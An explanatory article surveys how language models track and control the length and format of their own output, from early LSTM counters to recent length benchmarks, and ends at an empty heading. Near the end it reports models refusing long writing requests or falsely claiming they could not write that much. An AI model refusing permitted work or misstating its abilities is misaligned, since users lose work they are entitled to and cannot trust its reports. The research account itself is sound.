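# How language models monitor and control properties of their own output

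## What a language model would have to keep track of as it writes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them for a 200-word summary or a table with four columns. Companies also run models as agents, which use tools to work through a task over many steps, often under a limit on how much text they may produce. Language models usually have no built-in word counter or stored outline, yet they often end a line, an answer or a task at about the right place. To explain this, researchers study which properties of its own output a model tracks as it writes, and whether the tracking affects the writing.

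### How a model writes

A language model receives and produces text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build this vocabulary, repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede".

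Nothing in "ede" shows how many letters it stands for, and Barolo gives this as the reason models could not count the r's in "strawberry" until recently. Words are no easier to count. A common rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, but the rule is loose. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five.

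Each token number becomes a hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Almost all current models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the hidden state in a transformer as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. Another part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text.

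A transformer gets some information about each token's position in the sequence. That position is counted in tokens, so the model would still have to work out how many words its answer contains. The prompt and answer together must also fit within a maximum length, the context window.

Writing stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. This token sits in the vocabulary beside the ordinary ones and competes with them for the highest score. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026), a study of small networks of an older design, expresses the competition as a margin:

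margin = score of the end-of-sequence token − highest score of any other token

The network keeps writing while the margin is zero or below, and stops once it rises above zero. (Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so for them a higher margin only makes stopping more likely.) Anything a model tracks about length therefore has to act on this margin or on the choice of words leading up to it. Training a network to stop can also have side effects. *The Devil is in the EOS*, a 2025 paper on image captions, describes a 2020 experiment in which Newman and colleagues trained a network on nested brackets without an end-of-sequence token. The paper reports that the network could then handle sequences up to ten times longer than those in its training data. The proposed explanation is that the token gives a network an implicit counter tied to the lengths of its training sequences.

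### Fifty words in three bullet points

Suppose a user asks for exactly 50 words on the causes of the First World War, in three bullet points. At roughly four tokens for every three words, the answer will take about 67 tokens, plus some for the bullets and line breaks. The exact number depends on which words the model picks, so counting tokens is not enough. The model would have to count only the tokens that begin a new word, leaving out the bullet marks.

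Suppose a model has to write a 50-word answer in three bullets. After 30 words, it is partway through the second bullet and has 20 words left to finish that point and write the third. After 44 words, it needs a sentence that can end naturally within six more, and one that starts with "Although" at that point probably won't fit. The model therefore has to choose its content with the ending in mind well before it gets there.

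The example calls for four quantities:

| Quantity | After 30 of the 50 words | Can a reader work it out from the text so far? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length so far | 30 words, perhaps 40 tokens | Yes, by counting |
| Remaining length, or budget | 20 words allowed; the number still to come is open | The budget, yes; the remaining length, no |
| Format state | Inside the second bullet of three | Yes |
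| Position in a plan | One cause covered, one half explained, one to come | Only the part already written |

Anyone with the request and the half-written answer could work out the length so far and the format state. Remaining length depends on text that does not exist yet. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of tokens left before the end-of-sequence token. It can differ from the budget, which is a limit or a target: a model with a budget of 20 words may go on to write 34. Because the choice of tokens is partly random, the same prompt also yields answers of different lengths on different runs. Midway through an answer, there may be a range of likely remaining lengths rather than a single correct figure.

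In some tasks, the instruction fixes the length of the output, so the remaining length can be worked out from the instruction and the output so far. For example, the networks in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* learned to copy a sequence a stated number of times, and their internal states encoded the number of output steps remaining. A question about the First World War doesn't fix the length of its answer, so an accurate estimate of the remaining length would have to draw on something like an expectation of what the model is going to write.

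### Writing and rereading

At every step, the input to a model is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Attention only reaches backwards, so the hidden state at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. When a finished answer is fed back into the model, it therefore computes the same hidden states at each position as it did while writing. Merzouk and colleagues use this in their method.

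When a language model counts the words in its own answer, it may be doing the same thing it does with a newspaper article pasted into the prompt. It could have learned this skill purely from its training text, which contains many numbered lists and lines of fixed width. "Self-monitoring" of length so far and format state may therefore be no different from reading any other text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how models process their own answers and those of other models by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probabilities over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, trained only to predict text, had almost the same entropy on its own answers as on other models' answers. The version further trained as an assistant had clearly lower entropy on its own. This gap was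 close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

This is consistent with the point about rereading. The assistant version still works from the tokens in its context, and Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal measure of how surprising each incoming token is, given the model's previous prediction. But the effect does mean that a result about how a model tracks other people's text may not hold for text it writes itself.

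When a language model estimates how much of a newspaper article remains, it is guessing about someone else's choices. If the model is writing the text itself, the estimate is about tokens it will produce, and may help cause it to produce them.

### Monitoring and control

The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from psychology. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed a model of human memory with two levels, one that carries out tasks such as searching for a name and one that supervises them. Monitoring carries information up to the supervising level, and control carries decisions back down. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarizes it, monitoring covers progress toward the goal, and control covers how long the search may go on. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes control as starting, continuing or ending an action, which applies well to a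 language model as it writes.

Monitoring and control can each occur without the other, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) bases its tests on this distinction. A model that kept an accurate word count but still wrote 63 words when asked for fewer would be monitoring without control. A model that ended every answer after one short paragraph, whatever the request, would be controlling without monitoring, though its output would look excellent whenever one short paragraph was requested. A transformer's design has no separate supervising part, so the two words refer to jobs rather than components. Monitoring means that the model holds accurate information about its output, and control means that this information changes what it writes.

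### Four levels of evidence

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. For example, a researcher can ask a model for 50 words and count how many it writes. Success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, but not how it does it. A model that always writes one short paragraph could pass without keeping track of length.

Probes provide a second level of evidence. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a quantity out of a model's hidden states without changing the model. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. To build a probe for the length of the text so far, a researcher would run the model on many texts, label each hidden state with the word count at that point, fit the weights, and test the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it.

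The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimate and truth. Merzouk and colleagues illustrate it with a four-token answer, for which the true remaining lengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their hypothetical probe outputs 6, 3, 4 and 1. The gaps are 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 1 token. For comparison, a predictor that gives one fixed number at every position has an error of 5.5 in the same example. Researchers can also train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does about as well as the real one, the score reflects the probe's capacity to fit patterns and is little evidence about the model.

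Even an excellent probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says early work largely assumed that it does. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network small enough to check this by hand. It takes three numbers and outputs their sum, with three units between input and output. Unit A holds the sum of the first two numbers, unit B the sum of all three, and unit C the third number alone. The output copies B and doesn't use A or C.

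When the network's inputs are 2, 5 and 1, unit A holds 7, B holds 8, C holds 1, and the output is 8. A probe on A correctly reads the sum of the first two numbers on every input. But the network does not produce its output by adding the third number to that sum, because the output is still 8 when A is set to 100.

Something similar may happen in real models. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often a word occurs in a list of ten repetitions. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" every time. Yet probes recovered the right count almost perfectly from nearly every layer, including the one where "8" became the leading answer. Venkatesh traced the switch to a single MLP block, and disabling that block changed the wrong answer. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the count but fails to express it. The probe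 result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a longer list also makes a longer prompt, and the probe could be detecting prompt length instead of a word count.

Intervention, the third level, directly tests whether the model uses a quantity by changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction, scaled up or down, to the hidden states while the model writes. They can also erase a quantity or swap in its value from another text. For instance, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, read a count of characters in the current line from Claude 3.5 Haiku and shifted the model's line breaks by altering that count.

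Interventions also have limits. If erasing a quantity changes nothing, the model may still use it, because a second copy elsewhere could take over, as Barez and colleagues point out. Successful steering shows that a direction can control length, but not that the model uses that direction when nobody interferes, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge about their own steering result.

At the last level, report, the model can state the quantity when asked. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li and Xiong, 2025) found that models can learn from labelled examples to report only a small part of their internal activity. A correct report may also have little to do with how the model wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey instructed Llama-3.1-70B from the start to answer a request and then report whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer. In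 some runs they inserted an opening taken from the model's own answer to a narrower request, and the model could often tell. But they could reverse its verdict by altering the stored information about the user's question after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model checked the opening only when it came to give the verdict. Similarly, a model that correctly reports having written 50 words may have kept count all along, counted when asked, or repeated the number in the request.

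## 2015 to 2019: networks that learned to count, and networks that were given a length

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Stanford researchers Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained a small network to predict the text of *War and Peace* one character at a time, then examined the numbers in its memory. They reported that one of these numbers started high on each new line and fell slowly with every character until the line ended. The network learned this line counter in training without being programmed to, presumably because it helped to predict line breaks.

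A recurrent network, the kind most language researchers used before the transformer, reads a sequence one item at a time and combines each new item with a hidden state carried over from the previous step. It can't look back at earlier text, so anything it will need later has to be stored in that state.

### A counter in a memory cell

The Stanford network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from 1997. An LSTM has a set of memory cells, each holding one number, and updates each cell at every step:

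new value = keep × old value + write × change

The network computes all three settings from the text. "Keep" and "write" lie between 0 and 1, and "change" lies between −1 and 1. Suppose keep and write both stay at 1 and change is −0.01 for every ordinary character. The cell's value then falls steadily, dropping 0.7 over 70 characters. At a line break, a keep of 0 and a change of 1 bring it back to 1.

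Karpathy and colleagues found their line counter by eye. They ran the trained network over text, coloured each character by the value of one cell at that moment, and looked for recognisable patterns in the colours. Some cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015), a blog post from the same year, reports that only about 5% of cells had a readable pattern. It also calls many of its interpretations "slightly hand-wavy", because a network spreads most of its information over many cells.

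Among hundreds of cells, a few might match some pattern by chance. Karpathy and colleagues had better evidence from the network's predictions. In their copy of the novel, a line break came about every 70 characters. They compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20, which usually don't include the start of the current line. The LSTM gave line breaks a clearly higher probability. It must have been using something from further back, and the line-length cell is the obvious candidate. But Karpathy and colleagues did not change the cell's value to see whether the line breaks moved. Gurnee and colleagues ran that sort of test on a modern transformer a decade later.

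This cell's value falls as the line gets longer, but the cell could be tracking either the number of characters written or the number left. When every line is about 70 characters wide, the two are the same information, since 40 written means about 30 left.

LSTMs are unusually well suited to counting. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) compared them with the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design that many people treated as equivalent. A GRU updates its state by taking a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1. This keeps the state within that range, so a GRU can't keep adding the same amount to it, whereas an LSTM can because its cell state is not bounded in this way.

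Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM learned to use a cell as a counter and still worked at 256 of each letter. On longer strings, it began to reject correct strings and accept ones with an extra b. The GRU already accepted an extra b at 39 a's, well within its training range. The LSTM's errors came from small inaccuracies in its counting. If a cell goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b, it is off by 1 after 100 of each.

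### Why translations came out the right length

The neural translation systems of the time consisted of two networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Older statistical systems had an explicit formula for how long a translation should be, and their designers still had to add a bonus for every word to keep the output from being too short. The neural systems had neither the formula nor the bonus, but their translations were usually about the right length.

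*Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) begins with a tiny LSTM system that copied strings of a's and b's. The value of one cell fell by roughly the same amount for each letter the encoder read, and rose by about that amount for each letter the decoder wrote. When the value had returned to near its starting point, the decoder produced the end-of-sequence token.

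They then looked for similar cells in a full-sized English-to-French system. Using a regression, much like a linear probe, they predicted each word's position in the sentence from the values of the cells and checked which cells predicted it best. A handful of cells accounted for most of the prediction. Their values also moved in one direction during reading and in the other during writing, and the end-of-sequence token became more probable as the values neared their peak. In terms of the margin described earlier, the counter seems to raise the score of the end-of-sequence token. The evidence for this in the large system is that the two rise together.

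In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues found position cells again, without looking for them. They trained 18 LSTM systems on different data and languages, and ranked every unit in an encoder by how closely its behaviour matched that of some unit in another system. The two top-ranked units in one English–Spanish system both tracked the current word's position, so separately trained networks tend to learn similar position-tracking units. Position explained 92% of the variation in one unit and 88% in the other.

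When Bau and colleagues set the top 50 of the 500 units to zero, BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, fell by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. But the top 50 also included units that respond to particular words, so the drop can't be attributed to losing the counter. The counting units are also in the encoder, so they count words in the sentence the system is reading, not the one it is writing.

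Neural translation systems normally produced translations of the right length, but the translations they scored highest were often the wrong length. Translation software usually builds a sentence word by word and keeps only a few promising candidates, a procedure called beam search. In 2019 Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the single most probable output instead. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) reports that for up to half the sentences in one test set, that output was an empty translation, in which the end-of-sequence token came first.

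An empty output can be more probable than a good translation because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.5 at every word, its total is about one in a million. An end-of-sequence token with a probability of one in 10,000 at the first step is about 100 times more probable. So even if a network has learned to count and makes stopping early very unlikely at each step, the empty output can still have the higher total. The 2020 paper attributes this partly to using the same token to end sentences of every length, which leaks some of the token's probability into places where no sentence should end.

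### Feeding the length in

A network that learns length from examples also learns the lengths in those examples, which was a problem for anyone who needed a headline to fit a particular space. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) used about 3.6 million pairs of news sentences and headlines. The human headlines averaged 51 bytes (a byte is one character in plain English text), and a standard network's headlines averaged 38. The usual workaround for a longer target was a crude one in which software banned the end-of-sequence token, let the network write a fixed number of words, and cut off whatever ran over.

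Kikuchi and colleagues tried four refinements of this, two of which changed the network. One of the changed networks, LenEmb, received the remaining length as an extra input at every step. The software started with the target length, subtracted the length of each word as the network wrote it, and never let the result fall below zero. Each possible remaining length had its own learned list of numbers, which went into the decoder along with the previous word.

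For a story about bird flu and a target of 30 bytes, LenEmb wrote "two bird flu cases in turkey". If each word's length includes the space before it, the countdown would go like this:

| Next item the network writes | Remaining length it receives, in bytes |
| --- | --- |
| two | 30 |
| bird | 27 |
| flu | 22 |
| cases | 18 |
| in | 12 |
| turkey | 9 |
| end-of-sequence token | 2 |

With 2 bytes left, there is no room for another useful word, and in training the network had seen headlines end when the countdown was close to zero. The software counts the remaining bytes, so the network only has to learn how to use that number.

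LenInit, their other modified network, received the target length only once, before the decoder wrote its first word. The software filled the decoder's memory cells with a learned list of numbers multiplied by the target length, so a target of 60 bytes gave starting values twice as large as a target of 30. Kikuchi and colleagues chose the memory cells because an LSTM can learn to subtract from them as it writes, which is close to what Karpathy's line-length cell appeared to be doing.

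LenInit controlled length well. For the bird flu story with a 30-byte target, its nine best candidates were 28 to 32 bytes long, while the standard network's were 32 to 57. The target also affected the wording. For a story about the skater Michelle Kwan, LenInit wrote "kwan quits us figure skating" at 30 bytes, but at 50 and 75 bytes it used "withdraws from" and named the event. Meeting the target did not guarantee a sensible headline. At 75 bytes, LenInit's bird flu headline was "two people tested positive for bird flu in eastern turkey health conference", which is exactly the right length but ends with two words that look like padding.

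The changed networks tended to beat the workarounds at 50 and 75 bytes on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with human ones. At 30 bytes, the two did not differ significantly. Kikuchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few examples of such severe shortening.

### A transformer that counts down

LenEmb had a weakness: it learned each length separately, so a length that was rare in training got a poorly trained input. Takase and Okazaki (2019), in *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length*, found a way around this by using something the transformer already had. The original transformer marks each token's position by adding a set of sine and cosine values to its input. One of them is:

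sin(pos ÷ 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is the position, d is the number of values in the set, and i selects a wave, from fast to slow. Takase and Okazaki replaced pos in the decoder with len − pos, where len is the desired length, so that the pattern marks the distance to the end instead of the distance from the start.

Their decoder wrote one character at a time. The 7th character of a 10-character headline and the 23rd of a 26-character headline both have three characters after them. For the fastest wave, ordinary encoding gives these positions different sine and cosine values, (0.66, 0.75) and (−0.85, −0.53), while the countdown gives both (0.14, −0.99). What the network learns about being three characters from the end of a short headline therefore carries over to long ones. len was set to the length of the human headline in training and to the length the editor wanted in use.

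Takase and Okazaki measured accuracy by the average squared difference between actual and desired length. For English headlines with a target of 75 characters, a plain transformer scored 621, equivalent to a typical miss of about 25 characters. The countdown version scored 0.013, equivalent to one headline in 77 being off by a single character. LenInit is a fairer comparison than the plain transformer, which was not given the target length. LenInit scored 0.091, seven times the countdown version's error but still very good, considering that it had to keep its own count throughout.

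The countdown also worked for lengths the network had never seen. When Takase and Okazaki removed every headline of exactly the target length from the training data, the English score at 75 characters was 0.009. The effect on quality was mixed. ROUGE scores rose for all three Japanese targets and for the longest English one, but the ROUGE score based on two-word phrases dropped for the shorter English targets. Writing character by character also sometimes produced words unrelated to the story.

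The same idea soon spread to translation, where subtitles and dubbing scripts have to fit a fixed space. Lakew, Di Gangi and Federico (2019), in *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation*, tried two methods. One added length information to the transformer's position signal. The other gave the network a target class for the ratio of the translation's length to the source's.

*Machine Translation with Unsupervised Length-Constraints* (2020) compares different places to supply a target length in German-to-English translation, with the target set at half the source length. With no length information, translations missed the target by an average of 10.29 tokens. Stating the target on the source side, which the system reads before it starts writing, reduced the average error to 1.40 tokens. Putting the length into the decoder reduced it to between 0.16 and 0.19.

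General-purpose language models, which took over much of this work in the 2020s, are closer to the source-side case. When a user asks for 50 words, the "50" is just part of the prompt, and no software counts down from it as the answer grows, although researchers did later try countdown encodings in large models. A transformer also has no memory cell that it can lower by one with each word, so it has to work out its progress from the earlier tokens and their hidden states, then compare the result with a number that may be thousands of tokens back.

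## From 2023: asking a model for a number of words

By 2023, people could ask a chatbot for a 500-word essay, but the essay often came out at a different length. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2025) measured how large these errors were in 26 models, with targets from 16 to 8,192 words. Most models handled short targets reasonably well, but none consistently scored more than 40 out of 100 at 4,096 words and above.

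### From 16 words to 8,192

LIFEBench starts from 360 requests in English and Chinese, a mix of questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each request comes with ten target lengths, doubling from 16 upwards, and three kinds of limit (exactly, at most, at least), which makes 10,800 prompts. For exact targets, the score depends on the size of the miss relative to the target:

deviation = (words written − words requested) ÷ words requested

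score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the answer is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) otherwise

Zhang and colleagues penalize answers that are too short more than answers that are too long, because a user can delete surplus text. If a user asks for 100 words, a 90-word answer scores 61 and a 110-word answer scores 82.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best on exact targets, averaging 75.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.3 with its reasoning mode on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0. The other 23 models scored below 60, roughly the score a model would get by making every answer 10% too short. On "at most" targets, 19 models scored above 90, but a model could meet most of those targets with one short paragraph.

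The averages don't show how steeply scores fell as the target grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 81 to 37 as the target rose from 256 to 2,048 words. Zhang and colleagues also tested the maximum output lengths that companies advertise by asking each model for at least 32,768 words, or for about its stated maximum if that was lower. Even in the longest tenth of each model's answers, only seven models reached the target, all of them from the Claude and Qwen families. Most of the others stopped far below their own token limits, so those limits were not what kept their answers short.

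*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) covered a shorter range, from 5 to 254 words, but accepted only exact answers. In one part of its length task, models count the words in a given string. In the other, they write a sentence of an exact length on a topic, such as 37 words about climate. The combined task also has Chinese and Korean versions. Humans got 98.17% right on a sample of it. OpenAI's o3 got 93.67%, and the next best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52.17%. Among other well-known models, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.58% and Claude Opus 4 got 28.65%.

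Averaged over all models, accuracy at writing to a requested length fell from over 60% for targets under 10 words to less than 10% for targets over 75 words. Accuracy at counting fell almost as sharply. o3 stayed between 80% and 100% on both tasks across the whole range.

LIFEBench offers one possible explanation for o3's result. Zhang and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text and found that the model wrote a draft, counted its words and revised it before answering. This helped somewhat with short targets and failed with long ones. A 250-word answer is short enough to draft and count, so o3 may have done the same. But reasoning text doesn't always help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 47.7 on LIFEBench's exact targets, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, scored 54.3.

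### Five words, or "Au"

Newer models still miss very short targets. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 62.7%. The average for 11 models was 49.5%, although the typical miss was less than one word. The test capped outputs at 120 tokens and turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, leaving little room to draft and count.

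Zhan and colleagues then changed the wording of the request and kept everything else the same. This table gives the percentage of exact answers in one of their comparisons:

| Request | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Average of nine models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 80.7 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 54.9 |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 35.7 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 36.7 |
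| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 83.0 | 44.7 | 42.0 | 33.8 |

The second wording more than halved the score of Claude Opus 4.8 and barely affected the other two models in the table. Bad counting can't explain the drop, because the answers are no harder to count. In another comparison, GPT-5.5 met a five-word target with "Gold's chemical symbol is Au.", but when the request became "Use no word count except 5", it answered "Au". It probably didn't lose count, and seems instead to have treated the number as something other than a target.

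So a low score on a length test can have causes other than poor tracking, and ranking models by their scores on a single wording is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 came first among the 11 models with the plain request but fifth with "Use no word count except N".

### What a transformer can count

For longer texts, counting is a plausible source of trouble. A recurrent network can add one to a running total at every word, but a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such steps it can take before it has to answer. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains that a model can get around this limit by writing out the count. Each number it writes becomes input for the next step, as in Claude's drafts.

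Without writing out intermediate steps, a transformer has to count with attention, which takes averages and so loses the total. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a transformer layer with no position information gives the same output for a text as for that text written twice in a row, although every count has doubled. Position information removes this particular obstacle, because multiplying a proportion by the text's length gives a count.

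Their main results are about a narrower task, counting how often one particular token occurs. The simplest method gives every token in the vocabulary its own axis. If the vocabulary has three tokens, a is (1, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0) and c is (0, 0, 1). Adding the vectors for the text "a a b a c" gives (3, 1, 1), and the first number is the count of a's.

This only works if the hidden state has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. With only two numbers, c has to overlap with the others, say at (0.7, 0.7). The same text then adds up to (3.7, 1.7), so the count of a's is off by 0.7. A language model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its hidden state has numbers, so overlap is unavoidable. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once the vocabulary is at least twice the size of the hidden state, the method's worst-case error grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's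 length.

A second method has the token attend only to its own copies. If there are four, each gets a quarter of the attention, and the network has to turn 1/4 back into 4. This is easy for small counts but harder for large ones, because 1/400 and 1/401 differ by only about 0.000006. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that converts the fraction into a count has to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

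They also tested four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately with a number. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training contained more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did far better but still declined. Letting Gemma 2 reason step by step did not prevent the decline, because the model lost its place and its reasoning included tokens that weren't in the original sequence.

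These proofs don't settle whether a model can count the words in its own answer. Much of the difficulty in them comes from telling thousands of tokens apart, whereas counting words only requires telling tokens that begin a word from those that don't. A model could in principle estimate the proportion of word-starting tokens and multiply it by its position. Suppose the true proportion is 0.75 and the model's estimate is 0.76. After 40 tokens, the word count is off by less than half a word, but after 4,000 it is off by 40. A model that counted this way would do well on short texts and badly on long ones. The benchmarks show the same pattern, but they don't show that models use this method.

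*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can express far more complicated counting rules than earlier work had shown, including any that compare polynomials of the counts. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

### Do models know how much they have written?

In a simple check in LIFEBench, each model adds a word count to the end of its answer. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, models exceeded short targets but reported fewer words than they had written, and fell short of long targets but reported more. Both errors brought the reported count closer to the requested one. GLM-4-9B-Chat, for instance, reported the requested length even when its answer was far from it, so its report is weak evidence of whether it counted the words.

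Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, reduced this problem by separating the estimate from the request. In a study from January 2026, they had Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B summarise US government reports, with random targets between 100 and 400 tokens. They collected 1,000 summaries, gave each one back to the model that wrote it, and asked how many tokens it contained. They then compared two errors:

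estimation error = average gap between the estimated and the actual length

control error = average gap between the actual and the requested length

For all three models, estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. Tests with words and sentences instead of tokens gave the same result. Control error grew with estimation error, and the Qwen3 model that estimated more accurately also tended to control length better. Xiao and colleagues conclude that tracking length matters for controlling it.

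The shared growth is weak evidence for this, because long texts could be harder both to measure and to write to length without one problem causing the other. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are stronger evidence, because it estimated words much better than tokens and also controlled words better. On the government reports, it missed word targets by an average of 32.83 words and token targets by 108.65 tokens. Length can't explain the difference, since 400 words make a longer text than 400 tokens.

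The same result complicates a common explanation for missed targets, that models process tokens while people ask for words. If that mismatch were the main problem, token targets should be easier to hit. On the government reports they were easier for Qwen3-8B, which missed token targets by 52.04 tokens and word targets by 60.61 words. But when it wrote biographies, it missed token targets by 78.85 tokens and word targets by only 55.11 words. Perhaps models have learned roughly what 200 words looks like from human writing, which seldom mentions token counts.

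Estimating the length of a finished text is also a different task from tracking length while writing. In the experiment, the model is given the whole summary and prompted to estimate its length. While writing, it would need a usable estimate each time it decides whether to add another sentence, without being prompted for one. So a poor estimate afterwards doesn't prove that the model had none while writing.

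### A true count at the end of each sentence

Xiao and colleagues next had software do the counting instead of the model. Whenever the model finishes a sentence, the software interrupts it, measures the text so far and adds the result to the model's context, for example that the answer has used 120 tokens. The model then continues writing. The prompt explains what the inserted numbers mean, and the method needs no training. It resembles the countdown that Kikuchi and colleagues fed to their headline network, except that it gives the length so far, so the model has to calculate how much remains.

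Qwen3-8B changed as follows on the government reports. The targets were 100 to 400 tokens or words, or 5 to 30 sentences. An output counts as "on target" if it is within 10 tokens or words of the target, or has exactly the right number of sentences.

| Unit | Average error without counts | Average error with counts | On target without counts | On target with counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
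| Tokens | 52.04 | 22.81 | 15.20% | 58.24% |
| Words | 60.61 | 21.23 | 6.06% | 47.50% |
| Sentences | 3.83 | 0.57 | 35.59% | 79.47% |

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the quality of the summaries, and its ratings for those with word targets fell only from 4.95 to 4.93. Supplying information about the length so far changed the output, which is better evidence than the estimation test that lacking this information was part of the problem.

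A count that arrives at the end of a sentence can't guide the model while it writes the next one, so some error is to be expected when the target is a number of words. When the target is a number of sentences, the count is complete at every point where the model could stop, but Qwen3-8B still missed about one target in five. It hit 94.81% of sentence targets when Xiao and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, so most of those misses came from not using the count properly. The same kind of example raised the average error on word targets from 21.23 to 51.17 words.

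A model can also use the count but plan its content badly. On open questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for long explanations, the inserted counts cut Qwen3-8B's average word error from 46.09 to 20.86. But the quality rating for those answers fell from 8.06 to 7.50, and for answers with token targets, from 7.83 to 6.78. Xiao and colleagues observe that the model sometimes reached the target length at the expense of the answer. A government report supplies plenty of material to include or leave out, but with an open question the model has to decide what would fill 300 words.

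Fine-tuning largely fixed this. Xiao and colleagues took the model's own answers, set each target close to the length the answer already had, inserted true counts after the sentences, and trained the model on the result. The word error dropped to 14.10 and the quality rating returned to 8.07, but the rate of exact sentence counts fell from 91.15% to 78.60%.

### Stopping out of habit

When a model stops at 1,500 words after a request for 8,000, a likely cause is that it has learned how long answers usually are. If few answers in the training data are longer than 2,000 words, the model will tend to produce the end-of-sequence token at around that length, whatever length the user requested. Poor tracking doesn't explain the shortfall, because even a very rough sense of length should be enough to tell 1,500 words from 8,000.

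LIFEBench gives some support for this. It includes two LongWriter models, which are versions of Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B with extra training for long texts. When the target was 8,192 words, they scored 22 and 32 points higher than the models they came from. But over all exact targets, the LongWriter version of Llama averaged 31.9, compared with 38.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its average deviation from the target was 102%, compared with 70%. The training seems to have taught it to write longer texts without improving its control over their length.

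Zhang and colleagues found that some models broke off early, refused, or falsely stated that they could not write so much. On average, such answers made up more than 10% of responses when the requested length was 8,192 words. A base model that had not been trained on safety and manners also produced refusals, so that training is probably not the only cause.

### Training a model to hit the number

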